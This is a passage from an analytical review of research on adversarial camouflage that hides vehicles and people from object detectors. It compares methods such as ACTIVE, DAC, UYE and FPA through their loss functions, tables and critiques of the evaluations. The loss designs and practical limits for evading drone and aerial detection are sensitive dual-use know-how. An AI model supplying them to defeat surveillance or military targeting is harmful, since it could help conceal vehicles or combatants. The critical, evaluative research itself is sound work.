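| Urban 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Night 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The arrangement of the patches alone therefore lowers AP by 0.3 to 0.5. The patterns also lowered AP on other YOLO models from versions 9 to 12, by an average of 0.37 but by only 0.18 on the most robust model. Detectors outside the YOLO family might behave differently.

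The effect depends on the exact colours. When the team recoloured an optimised layout with another palette, it performed about as badly as a random layout. Lightening just one dark green until it was almost lime raised the detector's AP by about 0.17. An army that repaints its trucks from woodland to desert colours would therefore need a new layout, and fading or mud might make an existing layout less effective.

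On photographs of real people, the patterns were much less effective. Pasted onto the person as a patch, they lowered AP by 0.02 to 0.07 more than a random pattern did. A patch covers less of the person than a full set of clothes, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from coverage and how much from the change from rendered to real people. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes the optimised patterns as indistinguishable from ordinary Voronoi patterns to a human observer, but reports no test with people. The claim is plausible because both kinds use the same polygons in the same colours. The team did not print the patterns and leaves physical tests for later.

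### ACTIVE's penalties for roughness and colour

A hard palette rules out every other colour. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, chose a softer limit for cars. Some of them worked at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, which also funded the research. Their total loss is

attack loss + 0.25 × smoothness loss + 0.25 × camouflage loss

The smoothness loss uses the same logarithm as CNCA's evasion loss. It averages −log(1 − difference) over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, so one sharp edge raises the loss far more than a gradual change of the same total size.

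The camouflage loss applies the same formula to colour. A clustering program first finds the dominant colours in the background images, and the loss then penalises each pixel by the distance between its colour and the nearest dominant one. The loss does not measure shape or placement, so a texture of randomly scattered background colours could satisfy it completely.

Suryanto and colleagues tested each penalty in four versions of their method. Triplanar mapping projects a small repeating texture onto the car from three directions, so one pattern fits any model of car. Random augmentation varies the scale, brightness and contrast of the training images. The figures are YOLOv3's AP@0.5 in percent, and the normal car scores 93.01. The share kept compares the texture made with both penalties to the texture made with neither.

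| Version of the method | Attack loss only | With smoothness | With camouflage | With both | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60.13 | 58.90 | 56.17 | 57.81 | 107% |
| Triplanar mapping | 43.70 | 43.36 | 42.04 | 50.87 | 85% |
| Random augmentation | 38.85 | 36.00 | 38.66 | 40.70 | 97% |
| Mapping and augmentation | 22.48 | 20.21 | 24.34 | 28.22 | 92% |

Smoothness alone made the attack slightly stronger in all four versions. The camouflage loss alone weakened only the full method, by less than two points. Together they reduced the full method's effect by 8%. In a wider search over both weights, the textures without a camouflage loss had the lowest average AP, so the camouflage loss seems to weaken the attack.

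ACTIVE loses little of its ability to evade detectors, but it also gains little in natural appearance. Suryanto and colleagues judged the textures by eye and found that smoothness alone left the colours bright and garish, while the camouflage loss alone left the texture rough. They compare the result to graffiti but concede that it is "still abstract", and people in the CNCA survey rated ACTIVE the least natural of the five attacks.

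Their printed test didn't use the most natural-looking version either. They wrapped a 1:10 model of a Tesla in the texture that lowered YOLOv3's AP the most. In the table above, that is the texture with smoothness but no colour penalty, a combination they call garish. AP fell from 90.83% to 8.75% on YOLOv3 and from 95.00% to 48.75% on YOLOv7.

### Resolution, painted area and colour, seen from above

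*Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough comparison of such limits. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Lab, wanted patterns that someone could apply with stickers or a brush instead of a printed vinyl wrap, which costs at least $2,000. They optimised one texture for many different cars, seen from above against satellite images of a district in New Zealand, and attacked the detectors RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 at the same time.

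They imposed four limits, alone and in combination:

- **Blocks.** The texture consists of squares about 15 centimetres wide on the roof.
- **Mask.** Windows and other parts needed for driving stay clear.
- **Free palette.** The texture has only a few colours, but the optimiser chooses them.
- **Fixed palette.** The texture has five colours, taken from the background images, and the optimiser only places them.

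The program enforces a palette by storing a probability for each allowed colour at every pixel. It sharpens these probabilities so that one colour dominates, renders the weighted mixture of colours during the search, and assigns the most likely colour at the end. Unlike AdvCaT, it doesn't group the pixels into patches.

The table shows how far AP fell, in percentage points averaged over the three detectors. The team used the simple renderer to make the textures and train the detectors. The realistic renderer is Blender, a 3D graphics program. Before the attack, average AP was about 99.8% with the simple renderer and 87.6% with Blender. The shares are relative to the texture without limits.

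| Limits | Fall, simple renderer | Share kept | Fall, realistic renderer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.97 | 100% | 63.17 | 100% |
| Blocks | 53.28 | 105% | 59.03 | 93% |
| Free palette | 46.17 | 91% | 64.95 | 103% |
| Blocks, free palette | 56.30 | 110% | 62.13 | 98% |
| Mask | 32.68 | 64% | 40.67 | 64% |
| Blocks, mask | 24.20 | 47% | 37.47 | 59% |
| Free palette, mask | 26.83 | 53% | 46.80 | 74% |
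| Blocks, free palette, mask | 22.97 | 45% | 37.59 | 60% |
| Fixed palette | 7.54 | 15% | 48.46 | 77% |
| Blocks, fixed palette | 9.62 | 19% | 48.92 | 77% |
| Fixed palette, mask | 2.56 | 5% | 23.11 | 37% |
| Blocks, fixed palette, mask | 2.53 | 5% | 38.32 | 61% |

Using large blocks barely weakened the pattern's ability to evade the detector, probably because of the camera's resolution. The team simulated images with 12.5 centimetres of ground per pixel, so a 15-centimetre block is barely larger than one pixel, and finer detail would not have shown up anyway. The same blocks might make the pattern much less effective on a car photographed from 10 metres away.

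Limiting a pattern to a few colours also has almost no effect on its performance if the optimiser can choose them, but performance falls when the colours must come from the landscape. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues found that unrestricted textures, whatever their starting point, developed colours near the extremes of what a screen can display. Those colours seem to account for much of the textures' effect. This fits the size of the target, because a car 4.5 metres long covers only about 36 pixels, which leaves little room for shapes. On people who fill much of the picture, muted palettes worked well in both AdvCaT and the Fraunhofer experiment, perhaps because the optimiser could use shape instead.

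The fixed palette's effect differs sharply between the two renderers. With all three practical limits in place, the texture keeps 5% of the free texture's effect in the simple renderer and 61% in Blender. The detectors had been trained on images from the simple renderer and were almost perfect on them, so a mild pattern may have been too weak to cause many misses. Blender's images were less like the training images, and more cars were probably close to being missed even without the pattern.

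The unoptimised random textures support this explanation. They lowered AP by less than 1 point in the simple renderer and by 14 to 18 points in Blender. In Blender, a random arrangement of the five landscape colours in blocks accounts for 36% of the optimised version's effect. Subtracting the effect of the matching random texture from that of each optimised one lowers the share kept in Blender from 77% to 63% for blocks in the fixed palette. The same correction isn't possible for the most practical design, which has clear windows, because there was no random texture with clear windows.

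AP also understates how well the free texture worked. In the simple renderer, the detectors missed 96% of the cars they had found before, after a correction for any they newly found. AP fell by only half because it counts low-confidence detections that a working system would discard. Measured by missed cars, with the same correction, the texture under all three practical limits succeeded 12.7% of the time in the simple renderer and 44.6% in Blender.

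Yeghiazaryan and colleagues scored each design for practicality, based on cost, ease of installation and effect on driving, but did not show the cars to anyone to assess their appearance. They also did not test a real vehicle, and their detectors were much weaker on real photographs, with an AP of 49% to 64%. They found incidentally that simulating varied weather during the optimisation moved many pixels away from the most extreme colours, which might be a gentler way to get muted paint than imposing a palette.

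### Changing the car's shape

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also let the optimiser push the car's surface outwards, keeping the left and right sides symmetrical. With the original paint and a limit of 40% of the car's width, AP fell by 53 points in the simple renderer and 72 in Blender. Changing the shape alone lowered AP more than a free texture did in both renderers. They conclude that it is less effective, but only the count of missed cars in the simple renderer supports this.

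Shape changes can make up for the effect lost by fixing the palette. With blocks, the fixed palette and shape changes of up to 20% of the car's width, AP fell by 38 points in the simple renderer and 71 in Blender. These drops are 74% and 113% of the free texture's effect, compared with 19% and 77% without the shape changes.

But a limit of 20% allows bulges of around 35 centimetres on a car 1.8 metres wide. Any passer-by would notice a bulge of that size on a hatchback, even if the paint looked ordinary. A truck might carry something that large under a tarpaulin without looking odd, but the team modelled only cars.

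### What ordinary camouflage does to a detector

The evidence is mixed on whether camouflage hides objects from detectors when it hasn't been optimised to do so. Ordinary military camouflage made the M923 army truck easier to detect for four of six models, and random camouflage clothing fooled Faster R-CNN about 1% of the time. The effect was much larger on a car, where Suryanto and colleagues tested a "naive" camouflage pattern that was not optimised against any detector. It lowered average AP over four detectors from 91% to 61%, which is 53% of the reduction ACTIVE achieved. In a second test on six detectors, it achieved between 40% and 57% of ACTIVE's reduction.

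The difference between the truck and the car may come from the training photographs, which probably include many camouflaged army trucks but few camouflaged family cars. The scoring may also contribute, because Suryanto and colleagues measured AP for the class "car", so a camouflaged car that the detector labels a truck counts as missed.

Distance and surroundings also matter, but most adversarial tests show the target close up. The Fraunhofer team notes that people are large and central in all of its images. TNO, the Dutch organisation that developed the peripheral-vision test, has studied harder scenes. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) used pictures of a person in a camouflage suit in rural and urban settings. For some pictures, they digitally inserted the person at many positions in a photograph,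 scaled to the distance. They measured how long viewers took to find the target and how far from it they could look and still recognise it, then compared both measures with the confidence of a small detector, YOLOv4-tiny.

The detector and the people mostly agreed about which targets were well hidden. Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet (2022), in *Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks*, had reported similar agreement for a soldier moving through a rural scene. So standard camouflage can work against a detector when the target is small and the surroundings suit it. At close range, the detector and the people no longer agreed, and Van der Burg and colleagues found the detector particularly sensitive to high-contrast elements that break up the body's shape.

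That sensitivity suggests how an adversarial pattern in military colours could work, since disruptive patterns provide shape-breaking contrast. It is also a reason not to substitute a detector's score for human judgement when the pattern is adversarial. The two agree on patterns that nobody designed against the detector, but an optimiser searches for exactly the cases in which they disagree. Duijnhouwer similarly argues that automated camouflage design tends to fit one computer-vision model rather than human perception.

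### Whether it helps to look like camouflage

Camouflage paint is expected on an army truck, so a pattern optimised to evade detectors would probably look ordinary if it used standard military colours. The crew benefits if the pattern defeats a drone's software, and loses little if it fails. But an operator who sees the truck on the screen will still recognise it at once as a military vehicle.

People don't expect camouflage on a civilian car, though they accept it on a T-shirt because shops sell such shirts. The AdvCaT ratings are therefore weak evidence about cars, and the CNCA survey didn't include a car in ordinary camouflage. Plain two-tone paint or a company's livery would be a better model for an inconspicuous car, and the results with free palettes suggest that using a few flat colours need not make a pattern much worse at evading detectors. The large plain areas in such paint schemes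 would be the difficulty. None of these methods required them, and ACTIVE's smoothness penalty is only a weak substitute.

Camouflage colours also don't guarantee a match with the terrain. ACTIVE and the overhead study both take their colours from a collection of backgrounds, so the texture suits the average scene but may not suit any particular one. Van der Burg used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the best designs, to find the best colours for hiding a soldier from the YOLO detector. The best set for one spot differed from the best set for the whole scene, and a test with human observers supported the results. Recolouring an adversarial pattern to suit each location would be a poor option, since repainting the Fraunhofer layouts cancelled their effect so completely.

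None of these experiments measured whether moving the patches to defeat a detector makes a truck easier or harder for people to see. A direct test would time how long people take to find each of two trucks in the same scene and the same colours, one with an optimised layout and one with a random layout. Equipment for this kind of test already exists. Duijnhouwer describes STANDCAM, an unclassified decoy shaped like an armoured vehicle, which a German military test centre developed to evaluate camouflage materials in real landscapes.

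## Patterns matched to the background and scored by a model of human judgement

Another approach fits both the palette and the placement of each colour to pictures of the scene, so that a person or vehicle resembles whatever lies behind it. It then alters the resulting texture to defeat a detector. Success in the first step is usually measured by the difference in pixel values between the object and its surroundings. But people may notice an object even when that difference is small, so a method from 2026 adds a model trained to imitate human judgement.

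### Match the scene, then add the attack

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, separated the two goals in a method called Dual Adversarial Camouflage (DAC). The first stage ignores the detector. It renders the object from many angles and adjusts the texture to minimise the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference in pixel values between the object and images of the scene. The second stage optimises another texture against YOLOv3:

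total loss = detector's confidence + a × squared difference from the first texture + b × roughness

Averaging over many scene images tends to produce muted colours when the surroundings vary. Suppose a point on a car door appears in front of dark asphalt (0.2, on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1) in half the images and bright sky (0.8) in the other half. Painting the point 0.2 matches half the images perfectly and is off by 0.6 in the rest, for an average squared error of 0.18. A mid-grey of 0.5 is always off by 0.3, for an average squared error of 0.09. Minimising the error therefore produces grey, which matches neither background. In a desert, the average colour is already a fairly good match. The problem disappears if the vehicle only has to match a single photograph, as in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*.

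Sun and colleagues tested DAC mainly on computer-rendered people. The table shows the share of images in which YOLOv3 missed the person, with the MSE in brackets. "One stage" means they optimised for the match and the attack together from the start.

| Scene | Unaltered person | Match only | One stage | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter valley | 0% (858) | 27.4% (252) | 69.4% (408) | 74.6% (327) |
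| Forest | 0% (729) | 31.2% (169) | 69.4% (389) | 76.2% (299) |
| Desert | 0% (1,377) | 70.2% (118) | 84.4% (833) | 90.0% (525) |

Matching the pattern to the scene without adding the attack produced 37% of DAC's effect in the winter valley, 41% in the forest and 78% in the desert. Adding the attack raised the MSE by 30% in the winter valley and more than quadrupled it in the desert, although Sun and colleagues claim that it does not impair naturalness.

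DAC beat the one-stage version on both measures in every scene, so the one-stage search was not finding the best available textures. DAC may have done better because its second stage has an easier target. It compares the texture with one fixed texture, point by point, instead of comparing rendered views with many different scenes. This is more likely than Sun and colleagues' explanation, which is that the first stage gives the second a better starting point. According to their algorithm, the second stage starts from random noise, and in this test it replaced the texture on the whole body, so the first texture influenced the result only through the colour penalty.

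The attack can also alter only part of the matched surface. The model of the person has 1,840 small faces, and Sun and colleagues chose which ones to alter using differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best selections. In one scene, altering 800 faces chosen this way made the detector miss the person 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for 800 random faces and 65.1% for 1,600 random ones.

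They also tried giving each scene image its own matched texture, as a colour-changing surface might. This lowered the MSE by only about 10 and usually weakened the attack slightly. Images of the same type of scene may have been so similar that a shared texture matched them about as well.

DAC transferred unevenly across detectors. YOLOv5 missed the person in 87% to 93% of images, but Faster R-CNN missed them in only 23% to 49%. Sun and colleagues show a few examples with cars, trucks and planes but give no numbers for them. They did not print any patterns or ask people to find the camouflaged figures.

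### Drawing a vision model's attention away from the car

*Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-stage idea to vehicles. Its method, UYE, first fits a base texture to street scenes from the CARLA simulator, using the same squared-error rule. The second stage attacks the attention map of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained without labels, instead of a detector's output.

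Xie and colleagues reasoned that because all detectors have to pick out objects from the background, a texture that diverts a general model's attention from the vehicle should work against many of them. DINOv2's attention sometimes falls on the background, so they trained a small extra layer to direct it onto objects, using photographs with the objects' outlines marked. They then combined attention over the whole image with attention over four overlapping sections of it. When the attack used only whole-image attention and no naturalness penalty, adding the extra layer halved Faster R-CNN's AP from 0.138 to 0.069.

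The main attention loss is

average attention on the vehicle − 0.1 × average attention on the background

If attention averages 0.6 on the vehicle and 0.2 on the background, the loss is 0.58. Lowering the first figure to 0.2 and raising the second to 0.3 reduces the loss to 0.17. A second term penalises overlap between the attention map and the vehicle's outline. The full objective is

total loss = attention losses + δ × distance from the base texture + λ × drop in predicted naturalness + a small roughness penalty

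The weight δ keeps the texture close to the one matched to the street scene, and λ sets how much an automatic rater's score counts in the optimisation.

The optimisation never uses a detector, so every detector result for UYE is a black-box result. But Xie and colleagues chose δ and λ after seeing how different settings performed on some of the same detectors, which may make UYE look slightly more effective than it is.

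### A rater trained on 5,000 GPT-4o scores

To build the rater, Xie and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to score the naturalness of vehicles with seven kinds of pattern in 100 random settings. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to score the same pictures. With a plain request, its average scores for the seven patterns correlated with the volunteers' at 0.60. The correlation rose to 0.93 when the prompt included scored examples and told GPT-4o to locate the object, describe it and then score it.

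That 0.93 comes from seven averages, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o rates individual pictures. With so few points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.99. GPT-4o also rated the patterns people liked least too highly, giving CAMOU 3.6 when the volunteers gave it 1.6.

In the prompt's examples of scoring naturalness, a bus in normal purple paint received 10 and a car with a colourful pattern received 0. Xie and colleagues print a sample answer in which GPT-4o gives 8 to a vehicle described as "basically gray". The standard set by these examples suits muted camouflage that matches the background, but it would probably penalise graffiti or a bright livery that people accept as ordinary decoration. Xie and colleagues observe that people see cars covered in anime characters as artistic expression rather than an attempt to hide something.

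An optimiser can't use GPT-4o directly because OpenAI doesn't release the model's internals, which are needed to compute a gradient. Xie and colleagues therefore collected 5,000 pictures with GPT-4o scores and trained ResNet-101, a standard image-recognition network, to predict the scores. They call the collection a human preference dataset, although GPT-4o supplied the scores. PAN's automatic rater was instead trained on people's ratings and eye movements.

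### What matching does without the attack

The table shows AP@0.5 on simulated vehicles and naturalness scores from GPT-4o and people. LAP is a 2021 patch that starts from a cartoon, NAP is the GAN method that produced the dog patch, and TPA is a 2023 attack on attention. GroundingDINO is a detector that takes the object's name as a text prompt.

| Pattern | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | GroundingDINO | GPT-4o | People |
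|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vehicle | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.606 | 5.234 | n/a |
| Background match only | 0.247 | 0.452 | 0.540 | 0.341 | 5.598 | n/a |
| CAMOU | 0.310 | 0.298 | 0.448 | 0.225 | 4.229 | 2.416 |
| DAS | 0.120 | 0.325 | 0.310 | 0.146 | 4.017 | 2.550 |
| FCA | 0.151 | 0.212 | 0.278 | 0.202 | 3.994 | 3.733 |
| TPA | 0.182 | 0.291 | 0.478 | 0.232 | 4.587 | 4.800 |
| LAP | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.601 | 0.557 | 4.793 | 3.650 |
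| NAP | 0.382 | 0.313 | 0.543 | 0.495 | 4.976 | 3.500 |
| UPC | 0.370 | 0.382 | 0.479 | 0.356 | 4.950 | 5.833 |
| DAC | 0.235 | 0.280 | 0.490 | 0.252 | 5.104 | 6.133 |
| UYE | 0.137 | 0.218 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 5.855 | 6.016 |

The effect of the background match alone depends heavily on the detector. It lowers Faster R-CNN's AP from 0.479 to 0.247, which is 68% of UYE's full effect, but lowers Co-DETR's only from 0.596 to 0.540, which is 18%. The share is 55% for GroundingDINO and 31% for YOLOv8. These detectors already performed poorly on the plain simulated vehicle, so a mild change in its paint may have been enough to hide it in many images.

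UYE evades detectors about as well as FCA and DAS, the strongest of the older attacks, and people rated it much more natural than either. Its 2.3-point lead over FCA in these ratings is the best evidence in its favour, because the volunteers who rated it had no part in shaping the texture.

People scored UYE and DAC almost equally for naturalness, but UYE lowered AP further on all four detectors, to 0.277 on Co-DETR compared with 0.490 for DAC. UYE's improvement over DAC therefore seems to be a stronger attack at about the same level of naturalness. GPT-4o's scores, however, suggest that UYE also looks clearly better.

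### The cost of the two constraints

Xie and colleagues tested seven combinations of δ and λ. The percentages are shares of the unconstrained attack's effect, with the plain vehicle as the baseline. The last column shows the average attention on the vehicle predicted by DeepGaze, a model of where people look. Lower values mean a less eye-catching vehicle.

| δ (base texture) | λ (rater) | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | GroundingDINO | GPT-4o | DeepGaze |
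|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.124 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.040 (100%) | 3.784 | 0.395 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.280 (64%) | 0.171 (90%) | 0.144 (82%) | 6.317 | 0.393 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.380 (41%) | 0.246 (74%) | 0.236 (65%) | 6.449 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.317 (55%) | 0.385 (45%) | 0.141 (82%) | 4.629 | 0.365 |
| 0.0001 (chosen) | 0.1 | 0.218 (78%) | 0.277 (68%) | 0.120 (86%) | 5.855 | 0.360 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.406 (35%) | 0.469 (27%) | 0.224 (67%) | 5.566 | 0.326 |
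| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.439 (27%) | 0.539 (12%) | 0.323 (50%) | 5.573 | 0.284 |

On YOLOv8, the unconstrained attack lowers the score from 0.556 for the plain vehicle to 0.124, a fall of 0.432. The chosen setting lowers it by 0.338, or 78% as much, and raises the GPT-4o score from 3.784 to 5.855. It keeps 68% of the unconstrained attack's effect on Co-DETR and 86% on GroundingDINO. Measuring from the background match instead of the plain vehicle excludes the effect of harmless paint and lowers the shares to 71% on YOLOv8, 63% on Co-DETR and 73% on GroundingDINO.

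Adding a constraint sometimes improved both evasion and naturalness. With δ at 0.0001, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered AP on all three detectors and raised the GPT-4o score by 1.2 points. The earlier proof that a heavier naturalness weight can't help evasion doesn't rule this out, even for a perfect search, because it assumed a loss with only two terms. Here the rater could move the texture away from the base pattern, which would relax some of the limits that pattern puts on the attack. The optimiser also lowers attention in DINOv2 rather than the detectors' scores, and a texture slightly worse at lowering attention can be better at lowering those scores.

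Xie and colleagues conclude that increasing δ makes both detection and perception worse, but the DeepGaze scores contradict the claim about perception. As δ rises from 0 to 0.01 with λ fixed at 0.1, predicted attention on the vehicle falls steadily from 0.393 to 0.284. At the largest δ, the texture is close to the plain background match, which scores 0.272.

The rater has almost the opposite effect. With δ at zero, raising λ to 0.1 increases the GPT-4o naturalness score from 3.784, the lowest of any pattern, to 6.317, which is among the highest and well above the plain vehicle's score. The attention predicted by DeepGaze barely changes. Nobody showed these textures to people, so it's impossible to tell which model is closer to the truth.

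### Whether GPT-4o can grade a texture made to please it

The rater, a ResNet-101 trained on GPT-4o's scores, guided the texture's optimisation, and GPT-4o then scored the result. An optimiser can exploit a rater's errors just as it exploits a detector's. Small pixel changes that exploit errors in ResNet-101 might not raise GPT-4o's score, because the two are different networks. But ResNet-101 may have picked up GPT-4o's biases in training, and a texture that exploits a shared bias would score well with both.

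There is some reason to doubt the scores, because GPT-4o rates UYE at 5.855 and the plain vehicle at 5.234, as if the camouflage made an ordinary car look more normal. Exploitation of the rater can't explain all of this gap, because the background match, which was made without the rater, also scores above the plain vehicle, at 5.598. GPT-4o's score may reflect how well a vehicle blends in as well as how normal it looks, especially since its instructions begin by asking it to find a possibly camouflaged object.

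Agreement between GPT-4o and people is also weaker in the main test, where the correlation across the nine patterns that people scored comes to 0.76 instead of 0.93. GPT-4o scores UYE 0.75 points above DAC, while people score it 0.12 points below. A texture trained to satisfy an imitation of GPT-4o would tend to produce a discrepancy in this direction.

The human scores also varied between surveys. LAP fell from 5.375 in the survey used to test GPT-4o to 3.650 in the main one, and NAP fell from 5.365 to 3.500. The volunteers may have judged each pattern against the others they saw. These drops are far larger than the gap between UYE and DAC, so the scores don't show which of the two looks more natural. DAS, the clear winner in the survey by Wang and colleagues, scored only 2.550 in the main survey. The main survey has no human score for a plain vehicle to compare with even UYE's 6.016.

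DeepGaze, however, predicts more attention on the UYE vehicle (0.360) than on the plain one (0.244), the background match (0.272), DAC (0.340) or UPC (0.336). In simulation, UYE looks fairly natural to people compared with other attacks, but the evidence that it escapes notice is weak.

*MAGIC* (2024), which generates adversarial patches with language-model agents, also uses language models as judges. It reports average naturalness scores of 0.89 to 0.99 in six environments, compared with 0.20 to 0.77 for two baselines. Scores so near the top of the scale make it hard to see what still looks odd, and they need the same check against human ratings.

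### The printed patterns on a toy truck

For the physical test, Xie and colleagues printed the patterns on paper, stuck them to a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt with a phone. Their combined score rescales detection and the GPT-4o rating so that the worst entry on each gets 0 and the best gets 1, then weights the two equally.

| Pattern | YOLOv8 AP | GroundingDINO AP | GPT-4o | Combined score |
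|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 0.739 | 0.922 | 4.893 | 0.461 |
| Background match only | 0.898 | 0.864 | 4.789 | 0.270 |
| DAS | 0.715 | 0.619 | 3.762 | 0.500 |
| FCA | 0.775 | 0.731 | 3.954 | 0.367 |
| TPA | 0.741 | 0.877 | 5.194 | 0.561 |
| DAC | 0.776 | 0.844 | 5.576 | 0.623 |
| UYE | 0.838 | 0.802 | 6.073 | 0.680 |

YOLOv8 detected the truck with UYE camouflage better than the plain one, with an AP of 0.838 against 0.739. GroundingDINO's AP fell from 0.922 on the plain truck to 0.802 with UYE, a drop only a quarter as large as in simulation. Xie and colleagues still present the test as evidence that UYE is robust in the real world.

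UYE has the highest weighted-average score because of its GPT-4o rating, even though it made the truck easier for one of the two detectors to find. DAS evaded both detectors best but has a lower combined score of 0.500. The unpainted truck scores 0.461, which is higher than FCA.

The failure could have several causes. The toy differs in shape from the simulated vehicle, and a printer can alter muted colours. The background match raised YOLOv8's AP more than UYE did, so the grey-toned base may have made the toy look more like a real truck. Only DAS lowered YOLOv8's AP, by just 0.024.

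### FPA's concealment penalty

*Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* uses a simpler form of matching in its method, FPA. The team first finds the average colour of the background, c, and chooses an allowed fluctuation, r, on either side of it. For a texture pixel of colour T, the concealment penalty is

(T − (c − r))² + (T − (c + r))² = 2(T − c)² + 2r²

The penalty pulls every pixel towards the single average colour c, however large the allowed fluctuation r. The left-hand side appears to allow a range of colours, but the right-hand side shows that r only adds a constant, so changing it doesn't affect the optimiser.

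The 2024 version of FPA adjusts the weights of its diffusion model during the attack, while CNCA searches only the inputs of its image generator. Changing the weights can more easily make the generator stop producing realistic pictures.

The team trained textures with and without the concealment penalty for three kinds of scene. The table gives the percentage of images in which YOLOv5 found no vehicle with at least 50% confidence. The share kept is measured from the plain vehicle's miss rate, which was below 1%.

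| Scene | Without penalty | With penalty | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 91.08 | 83.56 | 92% |
| Grassland | 92.59 | 87.27 | 94% |
| Highway | 87.86 | 84.89 | 97% |

These are small losses, and the two textures differ only in the term of interest. But each scene had just ten validation backgrounds, and FPA's results can change sharply with the choice of loss terms. In another test, adding a smoothness penalty alone raised YOLOv5's AP from 0.226 to 0.534, while adding smoothness and printability together lowered it to 0.088. Without repeated runs, a difference of three to eight percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance.

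The penalty made the vehicle more similar to the background, as measured by SSIM and a comparison of colour histograms. The 2024 version dismisses earlier human studies as subjective and includes none of its own. The 2026 journal version adds a human evaluation, but its abstract gives no numerical results.

The physical test seems to have used a pattern made without the concealment penalty, so it is unknown how well the concealed version works in print. The printed texture's simulated scores are identical to those of a texture made with only the attack, smoothness and printability terms. The team photographed a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5 100 times with each pattern, and FPA lowered YOLOv5's AP from 0.995 to 0.442 and Faster R-CNN's from 0.995 to 0.529.

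### Clothing matched to the scene's colours

*VFACamou* applies colour matching to clothes intended to hide a person from a drone. A program estimates the background's lighting and dominant colours, and a diffusion-based generator produces the texture. But the colour penalty is still based on a military palette, weighted according to the environment, so the result can be closer to an approved green than to the colour of the actual trees.

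A texture made against Faster R-CNN evaded that detector 93% of the time in simulation, YOLOv8 66% of the time and YOLOv3 40%. Without training on people at several sizes, its success rate against Faster R-CNN fell to 59%. In the same test, which used moving bodies and changing viewpoints, AdvCaT succeeded less than 4% of the time, although it had succeeded more than 95% of the time against Faster R-CNN in its creators' own simulation. The gap shows how much these success rates depend on the poses, the views and the quality of the reimplementation.

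According to its abstract, VFACamou reduces "human detection rates". The phrase may refer to how often software detects a human, rather than how often people find the wearer, since the experiments involve no human observers. The team printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone, but scored the video only with detectors.

The only measure of naturalness is a colour-similarity score, which rises from 64.22% to 75.32% when the team adds the penalties on colour and local contrast. The team doesn't report the attack's success rate without those penalties, so how much they weaken the attack, if at all, is unknown. It also gives no score for ordinary green clothes, which might match the background better than either texture.

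### Repainting a pattern for a new place

In *CapGen*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose making an effective patch once and recolouring it for each new background. They extract three main colours from photographs of the surroundings and optimise which of the three each pixel should have. In their tests on patches that hide people, the arrangement of the pixels mattered more to the attack than the colours did, so they change only the colours when the background changes.

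The Fraunhofer experiment with Voronoi patterns found the reverse, but both results could be right. *CapGen* attributes an attack's effect largely to which pixels are brighter than others. Whether an attack survives a new palette might therefore depend on whether the palette preserves the order of brightness. This would also explain why the Fraunhofer pattern weakened when the team lightened a single dark green. A direct test would recolour the same layout twice, once keeping that order and once changing it.

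### Similar colours do not guarantee concealment

DAC, FPA and VFACamou all measure concealment mainly by similarity to the background, but research on camouflaged animals suggests that similarity isn't enough. A car painted the average colour of a street, for example, can still have a sharp outline, windows and a shadow. *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (2023) combines similarity with the visibility of an object's boundary, and reports that the combined score correlates strongly with human rankings on two datasets.

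*SeamCam* (Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a polar bear in plain view that an earlier measure scores as well camouflaged because its colour resembles the snow. *SeamCam* instead measures how well a program can locate the animal. A detector proposes up to seven regions that might contain it, and a second program traces an outline in each. The camouflage score is one minus the best overlap between the real animal and any combination of these outlines, so an overlap of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2.

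The measure agreed with 78.82% of 2,390 choices by 94 people about which of two animals was harder to see. The reported improvement over the best earlier measure was about 25%. If that means percentage points, the earlier measure agreed with people only about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

However, SeamCam would be a poor measure of adversarial camouflage because it uses GroundingDINO to propose regions. The simulated UYE vehicle reduced GroundingDINO's AP from 0.606 to 0.120. SeamCam could therefore give the vehicle a high camouflage score because the attack had worked on GroundingDINO, even if people could easily see the vehicle.

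## Vehicles restyled to match their surroundings in aerial photographs

Most of the background-matched patterns so far were textures for simulated or printed objects and had to work from many angles. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, starts from real photographs instead. The team built an image editor that repaints a vehicle to resemble something in the scene and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. They trained the editor first to blend vehicles in, then to defeat a detector. Comparing its output after each stage shows how much of the evasion comes from blending and how much from the attack.

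### What the vehicle imitates

The team tried two kinds of reference for the editor to copy. One is the band of pixels around the vehicle in the same photograph, so a car parked on gravel takes on the look of that gravel. The other is a concept typical of the scene. In the aerial photographs, the editor makes cars in residential areas look like houses, those in industrial areas like buildings, those in farmland like fields, those in car parks like trees, and those on highways like grass.

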